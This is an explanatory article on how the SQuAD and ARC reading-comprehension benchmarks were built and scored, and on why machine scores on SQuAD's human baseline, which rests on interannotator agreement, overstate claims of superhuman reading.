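# How Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks Saturate: SQuAD's Human-Level Scores and the Harder Science Exams

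## Two kinds of test: questions about a passage and questions from a science exam

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of questions about given passages, with reference answers collected from people and a rule for scoring a system's answers against them. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language-processing programs. The best known is probably the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in 2016. It holds more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph. In January 2018 computer systems passed the human score on it.

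Two months later the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, published questions of a different sort. Its AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions that examiners wrote for schoolchildren, mostly between the ages of 8 and 13. AI2 divided them into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set, the second made up of questions that two simple programs had both got wrong. On the Challenge Set, one of the top SQuAD systems did no better than guessing. Models have since passed the science questions too, but it took longer. (ARC has no connection with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a confusingly similar name.)

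### One item from each test

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrated *SQuAD* with a short paragraph about rain and snow. It first defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", then lists drizzle, sleet, hail and other forms, and ends with a line about showers. The ARC item shown beside it comes from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the science questions.

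| | SQuAD | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What causes precipitation to fall? | Which property of a mineral can you find out just by looking at it? |
| Text supplied | The paragraph on precipitation | None |
| Possible answers | Any continuous stretch of words in the paragraph | Luster, mass, weight, hardness |
| Correct answer | Gravity | Luster |
| Score from random guessing | About 1% | About 25% |

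To answer the SQuAD question, a reader finds the words "falls under gravity", sees that "under" marks a cause here and not a location, and answers "gravity". For another question on the same paragraph, "Where do droplets collide with ice crystals?", the answer is "within a cloud". Each answer is a continuous stretch of words in the paragraph, and the task is to find it. Researchers call such a stretch a span, and they call this way of answering span extraction.

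SQuAD offers no list of options, which makes pointing to the right answer harder. A passage of L words contains L(L+1)/2 spans, so a 100-word paragraph has 5,050. Even when Rajpurkar and colleagues let a program guess only among the grammatical phrases, it gave the exact answer 1.3% of the time.

The ARC question comes with four options and no passage. A child who gets it right knows that luster is the way a surface shines, which people can see, whereas finding a mineral's mass takes a balance and testing its hardness takes a scratch. None of this is in the question. A web search does not help much either. Clark and colleagues point out that no sentence on the web has the form "luster can be determined by looking at something", and that "mineral" tends to appear near "hardness", a wrong answer. They also released 14 million science sentences that systems could search, but they did not match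 sentences to questions.

So if one went by the odds of a lucky guess, ARC would be much the easier test. It fell later all the same.

### Benchmarks, test sets and leaderboards

Orr and Kang (2024) quote a common definition of a benchmark that requires data, a metric (the rule that turns answers into a score), and a community of researchers who have adopted the two as their shared way of comparing methods. SQuAD met the last condition quickly. By April 2017, ten months after its release, more than 17 teams from companies and universities had entered systems (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017, *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*).

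Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to "one simple trick", splitting the data in two. The system learns from the training set, which contains questions with their answers and which its builders may use however they like. Builders then compete for the best score on the test set, which contains questions the system has not seen.

The first serious system for SQuAD, a fairly simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built themselves, shows why the questions are split. Its F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, was 91.7% on questions from its training set but 51.0% on new ones. Much of what the model had learned was particular to the examples it had seen, which its training score alone would not have revealed.

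Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article, putting 80% of the 536 Wikipedia articles in the training set, 10% in the test set, and 10% in a development set that builders can use to try out a system before entering it. The test questions are therefore about articles that do not appear in the SQuAD training set.

A test set stays useful only if builders cannot tune their systems to it. Under statistical theory, the test set should be locked away, but Hardt remarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that machine-learning researchers mostly put theirs online. SQuAD followed the rule more closely. Stanford keeps the test questions private, runs each team's program on them, and ranks the systems by score on a public leaderboard. Nobody had trained a model on the test answers, so the early leaderboard scores were at least not inflated in that way.

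Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the top systems all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was used for some years to test new techniques. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts current accuracy on it at about 99.87%, which leaves almost no room for a better method to raise the score.

### What sort of program takes the test

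Nearly all the systems that matter here are neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers. To train one, its builders show it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and shift the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over the whole training set, usually several times. Training requires many examples, and this need strongly influenced how reading tests developed.

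A neural language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from the words around them, most often the next word from those before it. It can be trained on any text without anyone writing questions or labelling answers, because the text itself contains the words to be predicted. In training, the model can pick up facts, or at least strong associations between words. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast ___", which a model trained on the *Daily Mail* would complete with "cancer" without reading the article.

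Answering without the passage is a problem in a reading test, since the right answer is supposed to come from the passage. That ability might be what a system needs for a science exam with no passage, but language models were weak at it in 2015. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) found in *The Goldilocks Principle* that the best models predicted prepositions and verbs very well but did far worse than people on nouns and names, because they relied almost entirely on the few words nearest the gap.

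### From school worksheets to ARC

Giving machines children's reading tests is an old idea. For *Deep Read* in 1999, Hirschman, Light and colleagues bought about 120 short stories from a publisher of remedial reading material for American grades 3 to 6. Each story came with questions beginning with who, what, when, where and why. The tests were attractive because teachers had already prepared them, with answer keys, and there was a record of how children did on them.

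Their program treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words and chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question. For "Who gave books to the new library?", the sentence saying that Thomas Jefferson helped by "giving it 6,457 of his books" gets one point for "books". Reducing "gave" and "giving" to "give" adds a second point. A name-finder adds a third by tagging Jefferson as a person, which makes him a likely answer to a "who" question. The program was crude, but it found the right sentence 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 4 or 5% by chance. Hirschman and colleagues thought such systems could "quickly achieve primary-school-level performance" once they had more knowledge of language and the world, but it took longer than they expected.

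The next well-known test, *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013), was larger and more careful. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small jobs online, wrote stories for young children using a list of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old would be likely to know. The stories were fiction so that a system could not find the answers elsewhere. In one, a turtle named James orders 15 bags of fries, and the reader must choose what he did next from four options. The correct answer is that he went home without paying. At least two of the four questions on each story had to draw on more than one sentence. This was meant to defeat programs that only match words.

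MCTest came to 660 stories and 2,640 questions. That is plenty for testing a system and far too few for training a neural network.

In 2015 two groups got around the shortage by having computers make the questions. Hermann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Oxford, used the bullet-point summaries that the CNN and *Daily Mail* websites printed with each article. Removing one name from a bullet point makes a fill-in-the-blank question that the article should answer. One example reads "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the missing name, Oisin Tymon, is in the story. To stop a model from answering out of general knowledge, they replaced every name with a code, so that Tymon became "ent193". The method yielded about 1.4 million questions. Hill and colleagues, at Facebook, used children's books. A system reads 20 sentences, then chooses which of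 ten words is missing from the 21st. This produced about 687,000 questions.

Hermann and colleagues were confident that a good score on their questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked this by going through 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In 13 of them, the words around the blank appeared almost unchanged in the article. In 41, a single sentence paraphrased the question, and in 19 more, a partial clue such as a shared word or idea was enough. Only two required combining several sentences. They thought nobody could answer the other 25 with confidence, often because the automatic step that replaced names with codes had made a mistake.

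They also built a fairly simple neural network, which scored 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail* ones, well ahead of earlier systems. On the hand-checked sample it got 74 out of 100, when about 75 was the most anyone could reasonably expect. So about a year after its release, one of the largest reading tests in existence had little room left for improvement, and the systems that did well on it were mostly finding one relevant sentence and taking the answer from it. A hundred questions sorted by three people is a small sample, but two in a hundred is so low that a larger sample would be unlikely to show that the test called for much reasoning.

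Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, reported that a model with about 60 times as much training data had matched people on the children's-book test. But they doubted whether guessing a missing word in a story was a good test of comprehension.

Like MCTest, SQuAD used questions written by crowdworkers, but it had enough of them to train models on. Within about four months of SQuAD's release, newer systems had closed more than half of the gap between the Stanford group's own model and people, and Rajpurkar and colleagues expected the rest to be harder to close. In April 2017 Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang still described human-level performance as an open challenge, but systems reached human-level scores on SQuAD nine months later.

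Clark and colleagues, who created ARC, acknowledged that systems by then matched people on some of the earlier tests, but suspected that surface cues had been enough to do it. They tested BiDAF, a neural network that had been among the best on SQuAD. It scored 26.5% on ARC's Challenge Set, where guessing scores 25.0% and the margin of error is 2.5 points, and 50.1% on the Easy Set.

Clark and colleagues gave BiDAF a passage for each ARC question, made of sentences that a search engine found in their science collection. They also gave it extra training on science questions. A missing passage therefore does not explain its low score. Either the search found the wrong sentences or BiDAF could not use the right ones, and the score alone does not show which. Why did models reach high scores on SQuAD so much sooner than on ARC, and what had those scores shown?

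## How crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions

Models did well on SQuAD so early partly because the people who wrote its questions were looking at the answers as they wrote. Each crowdworker had a Wikipedia paragraph on the screen, typed questions about it, and highlighted the words that answered them. This produced many questions cheaply and also kept them close to the text.

### From article to question

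Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked pages link to an article. The subjects ranged from musical celebrities to abstract concepts. The researchers split the articles into paragraphs and removed images, tables and any paragraph shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs, or about 43 per article.

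SQuAD's question writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 jobs with a 97% acceptance rate. The work paid $9 an hour, and workers reviewed it favorably on Turkopticon, a site where they review the people who hire them.

The Stanford group asked workers to spend about four minutes on each paragraph and write five questions about it. Workers could write only three or four, though the screen marked this as "worse". They typed each question into a box, then highlighted the shortest part of the paragraph that answered it. In a reminder above every paragraph, the group asked workers to avoid the paragraph's words and phrases and encouraged them to ask hard questions. The group also disabled copying and pasting.

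The result was 107,785 questions, about 4.6 per paragraph, so most workers must have managed four or five. If they kept to the recommended pace, the writing took about 1,550 hours and cost about $14,000 in wages, or 13 cents a question. (This leaves out the marketplace's fees and the pay of a second group of workers, who answered the development and test questions again.)

### How the task shaped the questions

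Workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, which made it easy to borrow its wording. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues note in *Natural Questions* that SQuAD's writers often reused part of the paragraph in the question. Disabling copy and paste did not prevent this, since a worker could still retype a sentence with a word or two changed. From the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", one worker wrote the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The worker followed the instructions and changed "thronged" to "went", but kept the rest of the sentence and put "who" in place of the answer, "Students". Deep Read, the 1999 program that counted shared words, would probably have found the right sentence.

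Other questions follow the text's wording less closely. One asks what impact the high school education movement had on skilled workers. The answer is in a sentence about "an increase in skilled workers" during the movement, and the reader has to recognize that this increase is the impact.

Crowdworkers also had little time. Writing five questions in four minutes leaves 48 seconds for each, including the time to read the paragraph and highlight the answer. It takes longer to think of a question that joins two distant facts than to rephrase a sentence as a question. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, describe this as a general problem with crowdsourcing, in which workers who want to maximize their hourly pay work fast and reuse the same patterns. SQuAD's hourly rate may have weakened that motive, but workers still had a target of five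 questions.

Each answer also had to be one span. This ruled out yes-or-no questions, questions that required counting or adding, and questions about the main point of a passage, unless the passage stated the answer outright. Workers highlighted the smallest span that answered the question, so the answers are short. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found that the reference answers in a sample of 100 SQuAD questions averaged about four words.

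Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the answers in the development set by type, using grammar software:

| Type of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and other numbers | 19.8% | 19 October 1512 |
| Proper nouns (people, places, other names) | 32.6% | Thomas Coke |
| Common noun phrases | 31.8% | property damage |
| Adjective phrases, verb phrases, clauses and others | 15.8% | returned to Earth |

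The SQuAD paper presents this mix of answer types as evidence of variety, and the answers are more varied than those in the fill-in-the-blank tests, where every answer was a single word or name. But slightly over half are names, dates or numbers, and the wording of the question often reveals which type is needed. "When" calls for a date, and "who" usually calls for a person. The average SQuAD passage has 137 words and may contain only one or two dates or people's names.

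Finally, every question had an answer in the paragraph, because the worker who wrote the question also highlighted its answer. A system could therefore always pick the most plausible span, without deciding whether the paragraph answered the question.

### The case for spans

The Stanford group acknowledged that questions answered with a span of text are more constrained than the interpretive ones in advanced standardized tests. The main benefit of this restriction was scale. SQuAD had about 40 times as many questions as MCTest, all written by people.

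Highlighting an answer in the passage is quicker than writing a multiple-choice question, which needs good wrong options that are hard to invent. When Welbl, Liu and Gardner wrote science questions themselves, they found that inventing the wrong options was the slowest part (*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, 2017).

Spans also make scoring automatic. A program can compare the words a system picked with the words a person highlighted, so nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Tests with free-form answers cannot avoid that problem. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the example of DuReader, a set of Chinese search queries with written-out answers, which uses a word-overlap score called BLEU. Systems already beat people on BLEU, but this reflects the weakness of the measure more than the ability of the systems.

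Another advantage is that the paragraph supports the answer. Chen and colleagues thought that a quarter of the CNN questions they checked could not be answered with confidence. For 2.6% of SQuAD questions, at least one of the workers who answered them again marked the question as unanswerable.

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) argued in *RACE* that requiring answers to be copied from the passage lets a system solve many questions by searching for matching words, and excludes whole types of question. They doubted that this format was a good test of reading.

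Span answers were probably the right choice for a group that wanted 100,000 human-written questions in 2016, when the alternatives at that size were machine-made. But questions that are good for training a system don't necessarily test it well.

### Other ways of getting questions

Other groups changed one or more of these choices. Trischler and colleagues hid the article from the people writing the questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Google used queries people had typed into its search engine. Welbl and colleagues had crowdworkers write science questions from textbooks, and Lai and colleagues collected exams that teachers had already written.

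| Test | Who asked | What they had in front of them | Form of the answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | The paragraph | One span | 107,785 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | Headline and summary only | One span, or none | 119,633 |
| Natural Questions | Google users | A search box | A passage, sometimes with a short answer inside it, or none | 323,045 |
| SciQ | Crowdworkers with software help | A textbook paragraph | Four options | 13,679 |
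| RACE | English teachers in China | The passage | Four options | 97,687 |

NewsQA is the closest to SQuAD. Its question writers saw a CNN article's headline and bullet-point summary and asked up to three questions about what the full article might say. Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that shared too many words with the summary. A second set of workers then looked for the answers in the article. They disagreed on 43.2% of the questions, and for those a third set chose between their answers.

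This is more expensive, but it changed the questions. Workers agreed that 9.5% of the NewsQA questions had no answer in the article, and for another 4.5% they never agreed on an answer. Clauses make up 18.3% of the answers, compared with 3.7% in SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 questions from each test and judged that 33.9% of the NewsQA questions required some inference or combining sentences, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD. Hiding the article probably explains part of the difference, but the articles are also more than four times as long as SQuAD's paragraphs, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

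Natural Questions uses questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had entered into Google within a short time, and kept those that returned a Wikipedia page in the first five results. About 50 annotators then searched each page for an answer, taking 80 seconds on average.

The annotators rejected 14% of the real questions as ambiguous, incomprehensible or otherwise bad, and found no usable answer on the page for another 37%. Only 36% got a short answer. One person had asked "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", and the answer is no. A SQuAD crowdworker could not have asked this, because SQuAD answers had to be copied from the passage. The page explains what airplane mode switches off but does not contain the word "no" as an answer.

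SciQ was an attempt to apply SQuAD's method to school science. Welbl and colleagues first tried to generate questions with a program, but the results were poor. They then took paragraphs from 28 textbooks and showed each worker three. The worker chose one and wrote a question about it for 30 cents. A second worker checked the question and supplied three wrong options for 20 cents. Software trained on real exam questions suggested six wrong options, and the worker could use at most two of them. The 13,679 questions cost $10,415, or 76 cents each, roughly six times the estimated wage cost of a SQuAD question.

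SciQ questions look like exam questions. When Welbl and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of questions, one from SciQ and one from a real exam, people identified the real one 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. But SciQ questions often still follow the paragraphs they were written from. One asks which type of organism people commonly use to make foods like cheese and yogurt, and its paragraph states that mesophilic organisms have important uses in making both.

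SciQ helps to explain the gap between SQuAD and ARC. Welbl and colleagues also released a version of SciQ that included the paragraph but not the answer options. BiDAF, the SQuAD system that later did no better than guessing on ARC's Challenge Set, gave the exact answer to 66.7% of the questions in this version, only 1.3 points below its SQuAD score. So BiDAF could answer science questions that a person had written from a paragraph when it was given the same paragraph, and science vocabulary was not the reason it failed on ARC.

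In RACE, the answer does not have to be a span of the passage. The questions come from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues gathered 519,878 questions from three public websites and removed those with images, tables, duplicate articles or an unusual format, which left 97,687.

In one passage, set in 19th-century England when recipients paid for their letters, a girl named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him she does not have enough money. She later explains that she already knew her fiancé's news from signs he had put on the envelope. The exam asks why she handed the letter back. The teacher included the wrong answer "She had no money to pay the postage," which matches what she told the mailman, to catch students who stopped reading too soon.

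A crowdworker with 48 seconds is unlikely to write that question, and it would not easily fit the span format. Lai and colleagues counted 59.2% of RACE questions as needing reasoning. The figure for SQuAD is 20.5%, but different people made that count, so the two are only roughly comparable. The best system in 2017 scored 43% on RACE, compared with about 25% for guessing and a ceiling of 95% for people. However, researchers can only collect exam questions that already exist and cannot order another 100,000 for 13 cents each.

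All this suggests that the source of the questions matters a great deal, but it seems to matter much less for ranking question-answering methods. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 separately on several benchmarks and compared the rankings. SQuAD and NewsQA had a rank correlation of 0.87, meaning about 93% of all pairs of methods came out in the same order. For SQuAD and Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.84. Training on 20,000 SQuAD questions instead of all 88,000 hardly changed the order.

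This is good evidence that working to raise SQuAD scores was worthwhile, since the methods that worked there also worked on other tests. It does not show that a system that does well on SQuAD would do well on other text, because Liu and colleagues retrained every method for each test. They also compared only tests in the span format, which leaves out RACE.

### Crowdworkers, experts or models

Researchers now have a third kind of author available, the language model, and work from 2025 and 2026 allows some comparison.

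In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of 12 benchmarks, including ARC, against 19 rules that educators follow. Questions from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated by programs. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions seemed to break at least two rules, enough for educators to consider a question unacceptable.

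Exam questions had a different problem. Many are online as study aids, so models may have been trained on them. Models tended to score higher on questions that were online, but removing these left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places. The automatic checkers agreed with human judges only about 70 to 80% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

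Experts make mistakes too, particularly when the questions are very hard. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other specialists review the questions, and only 668 passed without changes. The specialists corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. On the revised set, the average score of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points. Crowd-written SQuAD questions are easier to check because anyone can read the paragraph each question is about.

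Model-written questions are cheap and often look fine. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two crowd-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. DROP tests arithmetic and comparisons on numbers in a passage, and CondaQA tests whether readers understand what follows from a negated statement. After the team had rewritten the instructions many times, 88.7% of the model's DROP questions and 72.8% of its CondaQA questions were valid. Researchers who compared them with the human-written questions often preferred the model's.

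But GPT-4 Turbo's questions were easier. All five models that Gill and colleagues tested scored higher on them than on the human questions, for both DROP and CondaQA. GPT-4o's F1 on DROP rose from 61.7% on the human questions to 84.8% on the generated ones. On CondaQA, the models also ranked differently on the two sets of questions. Part of the gap on DROP probably arose because its crowdworkers had to write questions that BiDAF got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo did not. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer one might write harder questions.

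Van Elburg and colleagues tried something similar with SQuAD itself. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia articles, and the researchers used these and 100 of the crowdworkers' questions to test systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They did the same with three other sets of human questions. The systems did worse on the human questions. Different search settings ranked in much the same order on both kinds of question, but the best language model often differed. The sample of 100 is small, but the results fit with what Gill and colleagues found.

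Van Elburg and colleagues suspected that a model's writing style may favor certain other models. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge with 43,282 model-written questions, checked for this by having Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 more questions from the same kind of material and giving both versions to 12 models. Qwen models did no better on questions that a Qwen model had written, and if anything did slightly worse.

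Classroom evidence on questions written with models is mixed. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that model-written reading questions for Portuguese schoolchildren were about as good as human ones, except that the wrong options in the human questions attracted more students. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), 25 students on an operating systems course scored lower on questions their instructor had written with a model's help, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Those questions stayed closer to the textbook's wording, a habit the SQuAD researchers had tried to discourage in their crowdworkers.

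Some groups now divide the work between AI and experts. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, researchers drafted questions with AI, and experts decided which to keep, checking among other things that each had a single correct answer according to the source it named. An audit by Balepur and colleagues gives this method some support. Among the audited benchmarks that did not come from student exams, SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test that experts wrote with models, had the fewest writing flaws.

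## How answers are scored and where the human score comes from

Two people who understand a paragraph equally well will often highlight slightly different words to answer the same question. One may select only a noun, while the other includes the phrase around it. SQuAD's scoring rule determines how much these differences affect the score. This applies to the human score too, because the Stanford group scored people's answers by the same rule as the systems' answers.

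### Exact match and F1

Before comparing two answers, the scoring program removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and ignores capitalization and extra spaces. It then calculates two scores.

The exact match (EM) score is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer after both are normalized, and 0 otherwise.

F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as a bag of words and counts the words that the two answers share:

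precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by returning too much text. If the reference answer has two words and a system returns the whole 137-word paragraph containing it, recall is perfect, but precision is about 1.5% and F1 is about 3%.

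In an example from Rajpurkar and colleagues, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the short answer is the reference, scoring drops "the" from the long one and leaves four words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. The long answer contains both words of the reference, so recall is 2/2. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and its exact match is 0.

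Most SQuAD answers are only a few words long, so one extra word lowers the score sharply. Trischler and colleagues point out that "1996" and "in 1996" are equally correct, yet either one gets an exact-match score of 0 when the other is the reference answer. (They put the F1 for this pair at 0.5, but the formula gives 0.67.) F1 can also be too high because it ignores meaning. "Not guilty" would get 0.67 against a reference answer of "guilty".

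To reduce the penalty for harmless differences, the Stanford group collected at least three reference answers for each development and test question. The program compares a system's answer with every one of them and keeps the best result. For a test of N questions:

EM = (100 ÷ N) × the sum, over all questions, of the highest exact match with any reference answer

F1 = (100 ÷ N) × the sum, over all questions, of the highest F1 with any reference answer

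So a system gets full marks on a question if it agrees with any one of the people who answered it.

### The second answer

The extra reference answers came from a second round of crowdworkers. Each worker saw an article's paragraphs and the questions, and selected the shortest span that answered each question. If no span did, they could submit the question without an answer. The Stanford group recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour, the same as for writing questions. That comes to 24 seconds and six cents an answer, according to *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

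The human score comes from these same answers. For every question, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer on the list as if a system had submitted it, using the other answers as references. On the test set, this gave an exact match of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8.

Most of the lost points came from differences over where the answer starts and ends, as with the monsoon trough, and few from real disagreement about the answer. The scores by answer type fit this. On the development set, people's F1 was 95.4 for people's names and 93.9 for dates, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. A name has an obvious start and end, whereas a clause can reasonably stop in several places. People also did about equally well whether or not the question was structured like the sentence that answered it. If they had been misunderstanding the text, they would probably have done worse when the structures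 differed.

### Why there are two human scores

On the SQuAD leaderboard, Stanford lists human performance as 82.304 on exact match and 91.221 on F1. It credits both numbers to the 2016 paper, but the test scores in that paper are 5.3 and 4.4 points lower. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the numbers come from two versions of the data. The 2016 paper reports results on version 1.0, and the leaderboard uses version 1.1. Miller, Krauth and colleagues at Berkeley later copied Stanford's procedure to build new test sets, and they describe the version 1.1 cleaning in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). The cleaning made the spacing in answers consistent, filtered out malformed answers, and dropped articles left with fewer than two questions per paragraph.

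This cleaning should raise the human score far more than it raises systems' scores. A malformed answer listed second counts as a miss in the human score, but it rarely lowers a system's score, because the program compares the system's answer with all three references and keeps the best match. In line with this, Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that an early neural network did about as well on version 1.0 as on 1.1.

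This is an inference and may not be the full explanation. Workers left blanks on 2.6% of questions, so blank answers could explain only about half of the rise in exact match. The first human score was also rather unstable. People scored 80.3 on exact match on the development set of version 1.0, 3.3 points higher than on the test set, although the Stanford group's model did almost equally well on both. With roughly 10,000 questions in each set, chance differences between questions should account for a point at most. Workers answered whole articles at a time, so a few careless ones could have lowered the test score.

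Whether a machine has beaten people depends on which human score is used. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists a system with an exact match score of 78.6 on SQuAD 1.1, which is above the human score in the 2016 paper but 3.7 points below the one on the leaderboard.

### What it takes to pass the human score

In the 2016 paper, the Stanford group said the human score was based on "interannotator agreement", meaning how often different people give the same answer. A system that exceeds this score matches the crowdworkers' answers more often than one crowdworker matches the others, which can happen even if the system reads no better than they do.

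Suppose 70% of people would answer a question with "monsoon trough" and 30% with a longer phrase, and both answers are acceptable. If one person's answer is scored against the answers of two others, all chosen at random, it has a 79% chance of exactly matching at least one of them. The chance isn't higher because when someone gives the longer phrase, both of the others have often given the short one. A system that has learned to always give the short answer matches at least one reference 91% of the time.

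The system is also scored against one more reference than people are, because a person's answer cannot count as its own reference. With three references, the system in this example scores 97% and is now 18 points ahead of the people, even though its answer is no better than theirs.

Most real questions are less ambiguous than this, so the actual effect is smaller. But Full Fact describes a real question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". The "Edinburgh" answer lowered the human score, but a system that gave the same answer would have got full marks, because "Edinburgh" is one of the references.

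Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledged part of the problem in 2018, when they wrote that the earlier evaluation probably underestimated human accuracy because it used a single person's answers. For the next version of SQuAD, they took a majority vote among several people.

Trischler and colleagues found a hint that systems pick up crowdworkers' habits. They gave the same 1,000 SQuAD questions to people and to their own neural network. The network did much worse overall, with an F1 of 68.5 against 80.7, but it beat the people on questions that were ambiguous or lacked the information needed for an answer. Only about 54 questions were of this kind, so the evidence is weak. Still, a network trained on tens of thousands of crowdworkers' answers would have learned something about which answers they tend to pick when none is clearly right, and a person new to the task would not have.

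Exact match is also the measure on which people do worst compared with machines, and the first on which systems passed the human score, in January 2018. Two months later, a combination of models from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University scored 83.9 on exact match, above the human 82.3, but its F1 score of 89.7 was still below the human 91.2.

The two scores together also show how far off the wrong answers were. An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so the gap between the two scores comes from partial credit on answers that didn't match exactly. People missed 17.7% of the questions, with an average F1 of about 0.50 on those. The combined models missed 16.1%, with an average F1 of about 0.36. So the models missed slightly fewer questions, but their misses tended to be worse. People had lost this advantage by July 2021, when the best system on the leaderboard, from LG AI Research, scored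 90.6 on exact match and 95.7 on F1, for an average F1 of 0.54 on the questions it missed.

### Other people, other scores

Two other groups have measured people on SQuAD, and their results lie on either side of Stanford's.

To compare SQuAD with their own NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues asked four English speakers to answer 1,000 questions from each. They scored the SQuAD answers against the second group of crowdsourced answers and got an exact match of 65.0 and an F1 of 80.7. The Stanford group had measured 80.3 and 90.5 on the same development set. The best published system at the time had an F1 of 77.8, almost 13 points below Stanford's human score and about 3 points below the new one.

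Miller and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers were a strong enough comparison, because the workers received no feedback and did not know the usual style of SQuAD answers, such as how much detail to include. So the researchers answered questions themselves. Each first practiced on 500 questions from the training set, comparing the results with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the development set, using the same interface as the crowdworkers. Their average F1 was 95.1, the same score that XLNet, the best system they evaluated, achieved on the test set.

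| Who answered | Questions | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four English speakers (Trischler and colleagues) | 1,000 from the development set | 80.7 |
| Crowdworkers, version 1.0 | Test set | 86.8 |
| Crowdworkers, version 1.0 | Development set | 90.5 |
| Crowdworkers, version 1.1 | Test set | 91.2 |
| Researchers after practice (Miller and colleagues) | About 1,000 from the development set | 95.1 |

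The human score on SQuAD can therefore be anything from about 81 to 95, depending on who takes the test and how their answers are compared. The highest figure is probably the best estimate of what a capable, motivated adult can do. But the people who achieved it were graduate students and postdocs, and some of their gain from practice surely came from learning to highlight the right number of words, which few readers would call reading comprehension. Systems get the same practice from nearly 88,000 training questions, though, so comparing them with unpractised people is hardly fairer.

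### Claims of superhuman performance

When systems passed the human score, CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Full Fact rated this claim wrong. It quoted Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, who said that the human evaluation was there "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". A low human score on a question is a sign that the question is vague.

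Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) made a longer case against such claims in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat people on six of the SuperGLUE tasks, and on SQuAD 1.1 the best system was 8.3 points ahead on exact match.

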